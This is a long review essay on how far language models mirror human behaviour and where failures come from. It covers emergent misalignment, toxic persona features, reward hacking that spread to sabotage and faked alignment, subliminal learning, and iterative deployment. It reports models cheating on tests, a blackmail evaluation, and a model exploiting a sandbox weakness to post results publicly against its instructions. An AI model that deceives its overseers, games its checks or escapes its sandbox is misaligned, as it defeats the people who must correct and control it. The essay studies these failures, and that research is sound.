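A human experiment produces one set of results, but a simulation of it can produce different results depending on how the researcher words the prompt. Bisbee and colleagues found that minor changes to a prompt altered the distribution of ChatGPT's answers, and that the same prompt gave different results three months later.

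Li and Ji found larger effects of this kind. Adding examples of similar respondents to the prompt made all three models more accurate at predicting individual answers, but it raised Claude 3 Haiku's average error on the treatment effects for environmental action from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt asked the models to reason step by step from values to beliefs to behaviour. It gave the most accurate treatment effects overall, but it raised the correlation between belief and action in GPT-4o-mini's simulated people to 0.75, further than ever from the human figure of 0.11.

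The researchers also rewrote the messages. One message told people that climate scientists agree. When the researchers reversed its argument, GPT-4o-mini predicted less effect on belief and policy support, as one would expect. Reversing the argument also lowered the predicted effect on action by 1.3 points, but removing the message's persuasive force raised it by 3.5. No people read the rewritten versions, so nobody knows exactly how they would have reacted, but it is hard to see why a message with the persuasion taken out would lead more people to act.

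### Base models and assistants

Most of these studies tested assistants, whose base models may have resembled people more closely before post-training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this by comparing base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. They used the same kind of score as for Centaur and a larger collection of experiments, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison.

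The differences were small. Binz and colleagues found an average loss of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. By a common convention, even 0.2 counts as a small effect. But for models trained to follow instructions, the loss grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models became better at predicting people.

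Post-training could cause some of this by reducing the spread of a model's answers. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two answers and the base model reproduces that split. If the more popular answer earns a reward 0.4 higher, training with β = 5 multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, and the split becomes 92 to 8. The model's most likely answer is still the one most people choose. If reduced spread were the whole explanation, post-trained models' most likely answers would therefore match people's choices at least as often as the base models' did. Binz and colleagues found that they matched less often.

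The gap was widest in tasks involving reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases, which training for correct answers then removes. If they are right, models improve in some ways by becoming less like people, because few users want an assistant that makes typical human errors in logic. Other differences are faults, such as assistants siding with users more often than human advisers do.

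Whether further training makes a model more or less like people depends on what the model is trained to do. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the model it was trained from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks that were not in its training data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 social experiments. In studies that were not in its training data, its predictions were 26 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers than those of the model they started from.

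### Which people the models resemble

Giving a model personal details about someone does not necessarily help it predict that person's behaviour. When Binz and colleagues told models what they knew about each participant in Psych-201, such as age, gender, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis, accuracy changed by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Age made no useful difference even in experiments on development, where behaviour is known to vary with age.

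Richer information about people may improve predictions. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues based simulated people on two-hour interviews with 1,052 individuals. The simulations reproduced each person's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the person did two weeks later. If someone repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the simulation would match 68 per cent. This is compatible with the Psych-201 result. An interview contains a person's opinions in their own words, whereas the Psych-201 sessions already included the person's earlier choices, which may have made the extra details redundant.

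Accuracy also varies between groups. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. They found that some models trained on human ratings leaned left, and that models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Ashokkumar and colleagues found GPT-4 somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. These findings don't conflict, because a model can express liberal opinions by default and still predict Republicans' reactions when asked to answer as a Republican.

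The evidence on differences between countries is less clear. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 predicted field experiments less accurately when they were set outside the West. Binz and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that Centaur's training data were strongly biased towards Western, educated and relatively rich participants. But in Li and Ji's study, a country's social and economic characteristics did not consistently predict how well the models did there. Only Chile, China and Portugal ranked in GPT-4o-mini's top ten for both answers and treatment effects.

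These results support the fairly strong claim that models often reproduce the average answers that groups of Americans give to written questions, and those groups' ranking of messages from more to less persuasive. Models match the size of an effect, the variety within a group and the behaviour of one individual much less reliably. These mismatches are good evidence that models do not reflect people in general, but a model that answers unlike a national sample might still be answering like the people who wrote most of its training text. None of the studies compared a model with those writers, since nobody has a sample of them to test.

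## Experiments that trace a failure to the text or to later training

Comparing a model with human test-takers shows how closely it resembles people, but not why. To separate the influence of the pretraining text from that of later training, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed.

Researchers can pre-train models on texts that differ in one respect and then give them all the same post-training. They can also train copies of one pre-trained model with different rewards. Or they can give a model the same test before and after post-training, which shows the stage at which a behaviour appeared but not which part of that stage produced it.

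### Changing the pre-training text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. One model trained on this text unchanged, and another on a version filtered to remove documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus a small share (about 1 per cent) of machine-written documents, including news articles, lectures and film plots, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

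The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant a good and a bad course of action. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether any effect extended to new situations.

| Pre-training text | Bad choices, covered situations (%) | Bad choices, new situations (%) |
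|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Guessing between two options would give 50 per cent, so the model that had read about badly behaved AI did about as well as guessing on the covered situations. Its increase of 6 points did not extend to new situations. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per model, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 45 to 9 per cent.

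Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34 per cent of the time, and the model given good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. But the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one after this training. Descriptions of malign AI made the finished assistant more malign only in versions where the researchers added the documents late in pre-training. Marks and colleagues cite the study for the broader claim that such descriptions make the finished assistant more malign.

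Supporters of the text view can claim that a change in the text alone changed behaviour and that the effect survived post-training. However, these models picked up AI's reputation in their training text, which is different from how people themselves behave. Supporters of the rival view can point out that the post-training didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, a method developers now use heavily. Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tried a similar late addition of text in 2026 and found that its effects often did not survive further post-training.

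### The coin toss before and after post-training

The coin-toss test in the persona selection paper compares the two stages of training directly. In each prompt, a coin toss decides between two tasks, and the model completes the user's message with the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually chose the result that led to the task it tends to prefer, and its base model did not. Marks and colleagues paired each of five preferred tasks, such as finding the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, with each of five that the model tends to avoid, such as calculating how to poison a city's water supply. They put the preferred task on heads in half of the prompts and on tails in the other half, so a bias towards the word "heads" cannot explain the preference.

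Both versions had the same pre-training, so the text alone cannot explain the difference. Supporters of the text view can reply that any decent character would rather roll dice than poison people, and that post-training only made such a character more likely. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the network may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it covers post-training as a single step. Developers would have to repeat it on copies saved after each stage, namely the example answers, the training on ratings and the reinforcement learning.

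### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Much less training can have a surprisingly broad effect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained finished assistants on programming requests answered with insecure code, without warning the user. The dataset had 6,000 examples, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, giving malicious advice and arguing that AI should enslave humans. Such broad bad behaviour after narrow training is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

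Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. Neither dataset produced the effect. The second result is more informative because changing the request changed the model's behaviour, even though the code was essentially the same.

The persona selection model explains this by what each example implies about the Assistant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a malicious programmer would slip in a security hole half the time and a well-meaning one 5 per cent of the time. One such example multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by ten, raising the probability from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the user asks for the hole, both programmers would supply it about equally often, so the probability stays at about 1 per cent.

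A less psychological explanation is that the model may have learned to produce flawed work only when a prompt asks for it, so ordinary test questions would not trigger this behaviour. This explains why the second control was harmless, but not why training on unrequested insecure code led to talk of enslaving people. The most obvious connection between the two is that people who would write insecure code unasked are more likely to talk of enslaving people.

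### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, looked for that connection inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect wasn't limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of the model on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answers produced misalignment in every field, and the correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

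The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. A person can often tell what each feature responds to. This autoencoder had 2.1 million features, learned from some of GPT-4o's pre-training text. The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after the bad training and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen. They strengthened each of these in the original model and narrowed them to the ten that most strongly controlled its misalignment.

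The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the badly trained copies. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm. Training a misaligned copy on fewer than 200 examples of secure code restored its good behaviour, which suggests that the bad training had shifted the model towards behaviour it was already capable of.

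These results are the text view's best evidence about emergent misalignment. One objection is that an autoencoder trained on pre-training text is unlikely to find a feature that later training created. The suppression result is less open to this objection, because weakening an old feature would have had little effect if a new one had caused most of the misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked what kind of writing persona features come from. They trained four open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. After this training, between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' replies to open-ended questions were misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, without any harmful training, made 62 per cent of its replies misaligned.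 Strengthening randomly chosen features, 50 in each of three models, produced almost no misaligned replies.

They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation, often from blogs and fan pages about fictional characters. Further training on such writing didn't reliably increase misalignment, though one might expect it to if the writing were the source. After training on human-written documents that another model had tidied up, at most 4.6 per cent of replies were misaligned, and in that case nearly a third were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, using the same documents as inspiration, raised Gemma 3's rate of misaligned replies to 10.4 per cent, with fewer incoherent replies. At the same training setting, questions and answers inspired by random documents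 led to a rate of 4.0 per cent.

Both the subject matter and the form of the text therefore contributed. Vetter and colleagues suggest that further training may link the assistant's role to a character the model has already learned, and that an answer in the assistant's voice does this more efficiently than a blog post about a villain. They could not test whether the documents had created the features, because that would have required pre-training new models without those documents.

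### Changing the reward and keeping the text

The wrong answers in these experiments contained more than errors, and a model trained on them might also have copied the style of whichever model wrote them. Wang and colleagues ruled this out by using reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model wrote its own replies, and a grader rewarded either accurate or inaccurate ones. The starting model and the type of question were the same in both cases, so the difference lay in the reward.

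Models rewarded for inaccuracy became misaligned in several of the four fields tested, and more so if they had never had safety training. In their private reasoning, they also mentioned characters other than ChatGPT more often, including a "bad boy persona". The same model did not go wrong in this way when rewarded for accuracy, which supports the rival view that later training started the failure. But a reward is a single number that can only make some of the model's own replies more common, so the details of the bad character had to come from what the model already knew.

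Those graders rewarded bad answers on purpose, which no developer would do in an ordinary product. Reward hacking is a more realistic route. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to cheat later sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to share their trainers' aims. Wang and colleagues had found a narrower effect. Their models that cheated on programming problems became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but scored zero on the main test of misalignment. The toxic persona feature was nonetheless more active in a model trained to cheat.

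MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the spread by stating during training that cheating was acceptable. The models still cheated, but they did not become broadly misaligned. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and it works like the educational request in Betley's experiment. If the reward alone determined how far a failure spread, the change in wording should not have mattered. However, Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested.

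### Testing the mixed account

Together these results suggest that a reward starts a failure and concepts from human writing shape how it spreads. Jose and Stastny, at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have come closest to testing this. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by using tricks such as ending the program before the tests ran, and its instructions included hints about these tricks. In a control version, the researchers removed the loopholes.

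The misalignment score was the average of ten measures. Eight came from conversations in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour. The other two gave the model opportunities to blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the cheating model scored about as well as models that had never cheated. The rise with cheating supports the claim that the reward starts the failure, and the effect of the instructions supports the claim that the meaning of the cheating affects how misalignment spreads.

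Jose and Stastny then tried to change that meaning in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 machine-written documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged in debate. After it learned to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than cheating models that had not seen the documents, which is evidence against the idea that a model's stated view of cheating controls the spread. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five comparison runs between 0.25 and 0.36. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores together, so chance would rarely produce such a clean separation. The documents had already worsened the model's behaviour in the blackmail test before it learned to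 cheat, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

Another experiment in the same study worked as intended. The researchers wrote roughly 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone, but a model that was trained on the documents and then learned to cheat gave many more answers based on consequences. Chloe Li and colleagues had found something similar in 2026. After a model was trained on documents linking a taste for certain cheeses to pro-American values, training it in one of these traits could produce the other.

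Jose and Stastny conclude that a modest amount of text can create a new association but can't easily override an old one. They think pre-training had already linked cheating with general wickedness, and that 200 million tokens of contrary documents were too few to break the link. This is plausible, but it explains away a result that might have refuted the mixed account. They did not measure the old link directly, and they used only one model and one set of tasks. The experiment does show that a model's favourable remarks about cheating are a poor guide to how cheating will affect it.

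A theory of human psychology has also predicted how the effects of training spread. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's claim that a core belief, such as being incapable, shapes how people react, what they notice and whether they try. They trained ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events, with each set of reactions reflecting one of six core beliefs. They then gave the models a questionnaire that offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. On the parts about topics absent from the training, such as coping and memory, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before.

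One error was that models trained on the belief of being unlovable shifted more towards feeling worthless. The clinicians who checked the questionnaire also confused those two beliefs more than any other negative pair. The researchers also predicted that models trained to feel incapable would withhold answers they knew. On factual questions they could answer correctly, these models replied "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. At most 0.1 per cent of their replies to Betley's questions were misaligned, so this was not emergent misalignment. The result supports the second half of the mixed account, because the researchers used a human theory to predict the spread before they measured it. Wu and colleagues add that other theories that divide beliefs about the self in the same way would fit equally well.

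### Traits that pass through numbers

Subliminal learning is harder to explain with human concepts. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced the experiment in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as loving owls, writes unrelated text, and a "student" that began as the same model acquires the trait by training on that text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical version. The teacher continues lists of numbers, the researchers discard any reply that refers to the trait, and the student trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The researchers then ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

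Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. In simplified form, let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix *J* describe how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by *Jd*. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by *η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where *η* is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

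*d* · (*η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = *η*|*Jd*|²,

which can't be negative. Unless it is zero, the step moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts were about. The same weights also produce answers about animals, so a liking for owls can come along with the numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different and the overlap can be negative.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the numbers carry a meaning that people might recognise. A model that favours cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Random noise in the weights should weaken such learned associations. But when they added the same noise to teacher and student, transfer of the trait became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that accidental structure in the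 weights plays a key role, though perhaps not the only one. Cloud and colleagues had also asked other language models to identify the trait from the data, without success.

Shared starting weights and text order can't be the whole explanation, because some transfer occurs between models that share neither. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models trained with different starting weights and orders of text. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in a comparison group. Among those students, the median increase in probability was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of text differed, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues also generated new number sequences that matched the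 teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another model family, OLMo.

The student doesn't always acquire its teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a different trait sometimes becomes more likely than the teacher's own. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to a particular animal or colour, whether their teacher loved or hated it. But when the teacher hated it, the students rarely named it as a favourite in their written answers.

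This experiment gives the rival view more support than the others do. A person would not come to love owls by reading random numbers written by someone who loves them, and a developer who read the training text would find nothing wrong with it. Supporters of the text view can say only that the trait is a human one and that it arrived through text, though a model wrote that text. It is hard to argue that the student model worked out what sort of character would write such numbers, when other models given the numbers couldn't.

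### Results that would count against each view

The strict text view would be wrong if the same reward led to the same broad misbehaviour in models whether or not their pre-training text described villains. Subliminal learning counts against the claim that every acquired trait reflects something a reader could find in the text. If the reward alone determined the failure, as the strict rival view holds, the misbehaviour would spread equally whether or not the instructions permitted cheating. Jose and Stastny found that the spread differed, so the rival view is wrong in at least one setting.

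The mixed account would be hard to defend if models became broadly misaligned to the same degree with and without loopholes to exploit, or if removing the link between cheating and other wrongdoing from the pre-training text left the spread of misalignment unchanged. The first has not happened so far, and nobody appears to have tested the second. Tice and colleagues report that adding examples of well-behaved AI to pre-training did not prevent emergent misalignment, but those examples were not designed to separate cheating from other kinds of wrongdoing.

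A direct test would pre-train one model on ordinary text and another on text without that link, then train copies of each with and without loopholes. If the mixed account is right, broad misalignment should appear mainly in the copy trained with both ordinary text and loopholes. Each of Tice and colleagues' pre-training runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, so two models of that size would need about 40,000 before any reinforcement learning. The models would also need more than 6.9 billion weights, because Tice and colleagues say that models of that size lack the abilities needed for realistic tests of sabotage.

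## Whether public testing follows from the mirror claim

After Tay, Peter Lee reasoned that because a system's behaviour comes from people, many people must use it before anyone can know its faults. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because even if researchers learned what causes every failure, developers would still have to decide how to look for failures in a new model.

### What a crowd has that a test team lacks

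The argument from the mirror claim to public testing relies on the variety of people who use a model. Suppose a fault appears only with a kind of person who makes up one in a thousand of the public. A team of 50 testers chosen at random has about a 5 per cent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of including such a person, whereas 100,000 users would include about 100. A company could recruit these people if it knew they mattered, but a fault may depend on a combination of circumstances that nobody on the team has considered. If 30 circumstances could affect a reply, such as the user's age, mood, language or reason for asking, there are 4,060 possible combinations of three. No team will write a test for each, but a large public will produce many of them just by using the product.

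This argument is sound, but it requires only that a model's behaviour vary with what people type, not that the model resemble people. A search engine's results also vary with what people type. The mirror claim strengthens the argument when a model takes on its user's tone or beliefs, because each new kind of user may then bring out a new kind of behaviour.

### OpenAI's version of the argument

The best-known version appears in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all mental work at least as well as people, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, it could learn little from earlier, weaker systems and could prepare only by treating them with exaggerated caution. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety"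 because a company makes the next system safe by learning from the current one.

OpenAI gives three reasons for releasing systems in steps: the company learns about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits. Its earlier *Our approach to AI safety* also said that society needs time to adapt, and added that everyone affected should have a significant say in how AI develops. Only the first reason concerns testing, because a release could give society time to adapt and provide benefits without revealing any faults.

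OpenAI's argument doesn't depend on models mirroring people. It uses Lee's other premise, that nobody can predict everything in advance, and assumes that each model will be similar enough to the last for lessons from one to apply to the next. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also doesn't promise to release every model. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI says it might test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed.

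### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's example of exaggerated caution was GPT-2, a text generator that it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who was closely involved in that decision, disputed this history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports him saying that OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments and shared what it learned at each step. He considered this to be iterative deployment already, and said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump.

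Brundage feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release. They would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping". This is a weak point in the argument for public testing. A company that treats a lack of evidence as permission to release a model has less reason to look for evidence beforehand, so the release replaces tests that should come before it.

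In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi defends OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 on similar grounds. The model turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that in advance, and a gradual release let OpenAI check while it could still switch the model off. OpenAI's critics had wanted the full model published at once, which would have removed that option. He supports releasing current models in steps, provided the company uses what it learns partly to decide when to stop. He also points out that a release does more than gather information, since ChatGPT's release set off a surge of spending on AI.

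Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual releases may expose people to harmful behaviour before a company has dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". His objection is compatible with the claim that releases reveal faults, since it concerns who may be harmed while those faults are being found.

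### Small steps and large ones

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could rely on this, because some new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones.

OpenAI's measurements partly support him. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways by replaying old conversations with it. Overall, this worked no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, because many of the rates had barely changed since that model, GPT-5.2. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying gave the closer forecast in 8 of 11 cases. Experience with one release is therefore a good guide to the next when little has changed, which is also when a company has the least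 to learn. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a change of this kind in a model built to work unattended for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub.

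OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured behaviour like this. The company observed it during limited, monitored internal use, paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is good evidence for watching a model do real work before expanding access, but weak evidence for involving the public, since the company found the behaviour internally. Even the limited use had effects outside the company, because other people competing on the benchmark saw the post before OpenAI closed it and used the model's method in their own entries.

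### Two gaps in the inference

Taken by itself, the mirror claim is a reason to expect that testing without the public will work. If a model mirrored people perfectly, a developer could learn how it would respond to an insult from existing psychological research, or by having one tester insult it. The more closely a model mirrors people, the fewer surprises its release should bring. The developer could also have another model play the public, if such models resemble real users closely enough.

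Lee could reply that a developer may know exactly how a model responds to each kind of person without knowing which kinds will use it or what they will want. This is the best defence of the inference, but the uncertainty is then about the users rather than the model, and a company can study users without giving them the new model. It can interview them or read their conversations with an older model, although those conversations still required an earlier public release. Simulated people are a less certain substitute because they tend to be too alike, and a developer most needs to hear from unusual users.

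The other gap concerns failures that models did not learn from people. Testers can't use what they know about people to decide where to look for these failures, and may find them only through a great many varied conversations. Someone who rejects the mirror claim could therefore want wider public use than someone who accepts it.

That argument has limits too. Developers can use what they know about how a model works to decide where to look for failures. For instance, they can test spelling, because models receive text as tokens, or tasks so hard that cheating is the easiest way to score. Public testing is also unlikely to find some failures. Automated searches found the near-gibberish strings that can make a model comply with harmful requests, and ordinary users are unlikely to enter one by accident.

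### Four combinations of cause and discovery

Developers may or may not need the public to find a model's failure, regardless of whether the model copied it from people.

| Cause | Needs the public | Does not need the public |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from people | A chatbot repeats what its users have taught it | A model writes hateful replies |
| The model's own | A model fakes searches far more often than tests predicted | A model miscounts the letters in a word |

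Failures that a chatbot copies from people may appear only once the public uses it. XiaoIce, for example, took most of its replies from stored conversations. A chatbot like this can repeat a new joke or slur only after a user has typed it. Testers can establish that it repeats people, but they can't list what the public will say to it over the next year.

Hateful replies are probably copied, since human writing contains so much hatred, but developers can detect them without releasing a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of such replies in ChatGPT rose from 17.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. By replaying the public's conversations with GPT-5.4's predecessor, they had correctly predicted a rise, but only to 25.1. They made this forecast without looking at the public's conversations with GPT-5.4.

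Errors in counting letters come from the model itself, and finding them does not require public testing. Anyone who knows that language models process text as tokens can guess that they will have trouble with spelling, and can check within a minute.

A clear example of a failure that originates in the model and requires public testing is harder to find. The best candidate is calculator hacking, the faked searches that OpenAI could have caught before release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast only 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but later found 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. OpenAI therefore needed real use to learn how common the failure was, at least until it improved its simulation. Even for that, users only supplied the conversations, and an automated grader identified the failures.

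These examples show that a failure's cause doesn't determine how developers can best find it. The best method also depends on what they want to know, since they need far more conversations to measure how common a failure is than to see it once.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

The strongest reason for wide use is numerical and has nothing to do with causes. If a failure happens in a share *p* of conversations, one conversation avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent conversations all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

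1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

OpenAI says replaying conversations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The table treats each conversation as one message and compares that rate with a failure 50 times rarer. The number of conversations in the last row is roughly the total OpenAI analysed across four releases.

| Conversations | Chance of seeing a 1-in-200,000 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million failure |
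|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| 600,000 | 95% | 6% |
| 1.3 million | 99.8% | 12% |

A tester needs about 3/*p* conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate *p*. So 5,000 conversations without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 1,700. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in 200,000 queries would happen about 5,000 times in a billion.

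A large enough public will therefore produce failures that a small test is unlikely to find. But *n* is the number of conversations, so the formula applies equally when a developer privately replays old conversations with a new model. Public use also reveals a rare failure only after it has happened to somebody, which may be acceptable for an arithmetic mistake but not for a failure that could do serious harm the first time.

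### When the assumptions fail

The formula is accurate only if conversations are independent, the people in the sample resemble future users, and someone notices the failure.

Conversations are not independent when one person has many of them. Suppose 600,000 conversations come from 6,000 people, and a failure affects only 1 in 200,000 people. The chance that the sample includes one of those people is about 3 per cent, compared with the 95 per cent in the table.

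Samples also differ from a model's eventual users. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also found that the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within a release than between releases. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this, but news events, seasons and new tools also affect what people ask.

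The table gives the chance that a failure occurs, which can be much higher than the chance that anyone notices it. If people notice a share *q* of the failures, the chance that they notice at least one is 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 200,000 and *q* at 1 in 100, the chance of discovery in 1.3 million conversations is only 6 per cent. Calculator hacking, for example, is a failure that users are unlikely to notice.

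Automated audits detect more, but an unfamiliar failure may need to recur before it stands out. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated a 95 per cent chance of catching all those that occur more often than about 1 in 35,000 replies. A failure with a rate of 1 in 200,000 has only about a 12 per cent chance of appearing at least ten times, even in 1.3 million conversations.

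Coordinated users, like those who attacked Tay, break the assumptions that conversations are independent and that test users resemble future users. Readers of 4chan shared the "repeat after me" trick within minutes, so later conversations copied earlier ones. These users also did not resemble the young people Microsoft expected to chat with Tay. The failure was at least easy to notice, because Tay posted the results in public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary users would stumble on such a trick once in 200,000 chats. If 300 of the next 5,000 users have read instructions for it, the rate rises to 6 per cent, 12,000 times higher.

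A developer therefore can't use a clean trial with ordinary users to predict what will happen when a crowd attacks the model, or use an attack to estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure. People who coordinate find failures faster because they can share notes and avoid repeating one another's attempts. Developers can get that benefit without a public release by paying testers to coordinate in the same way.

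### Searching for rare failures

Randomly chosen conversations are an inefficient way to find rare failures if a few questions cause most of them. A failure rate of 1 in 200,000 might come from a single question that one person in 100,000 asks and that makes the model fail half the time. A tester who thinks of the question will probably see the failure within two or three attempts.

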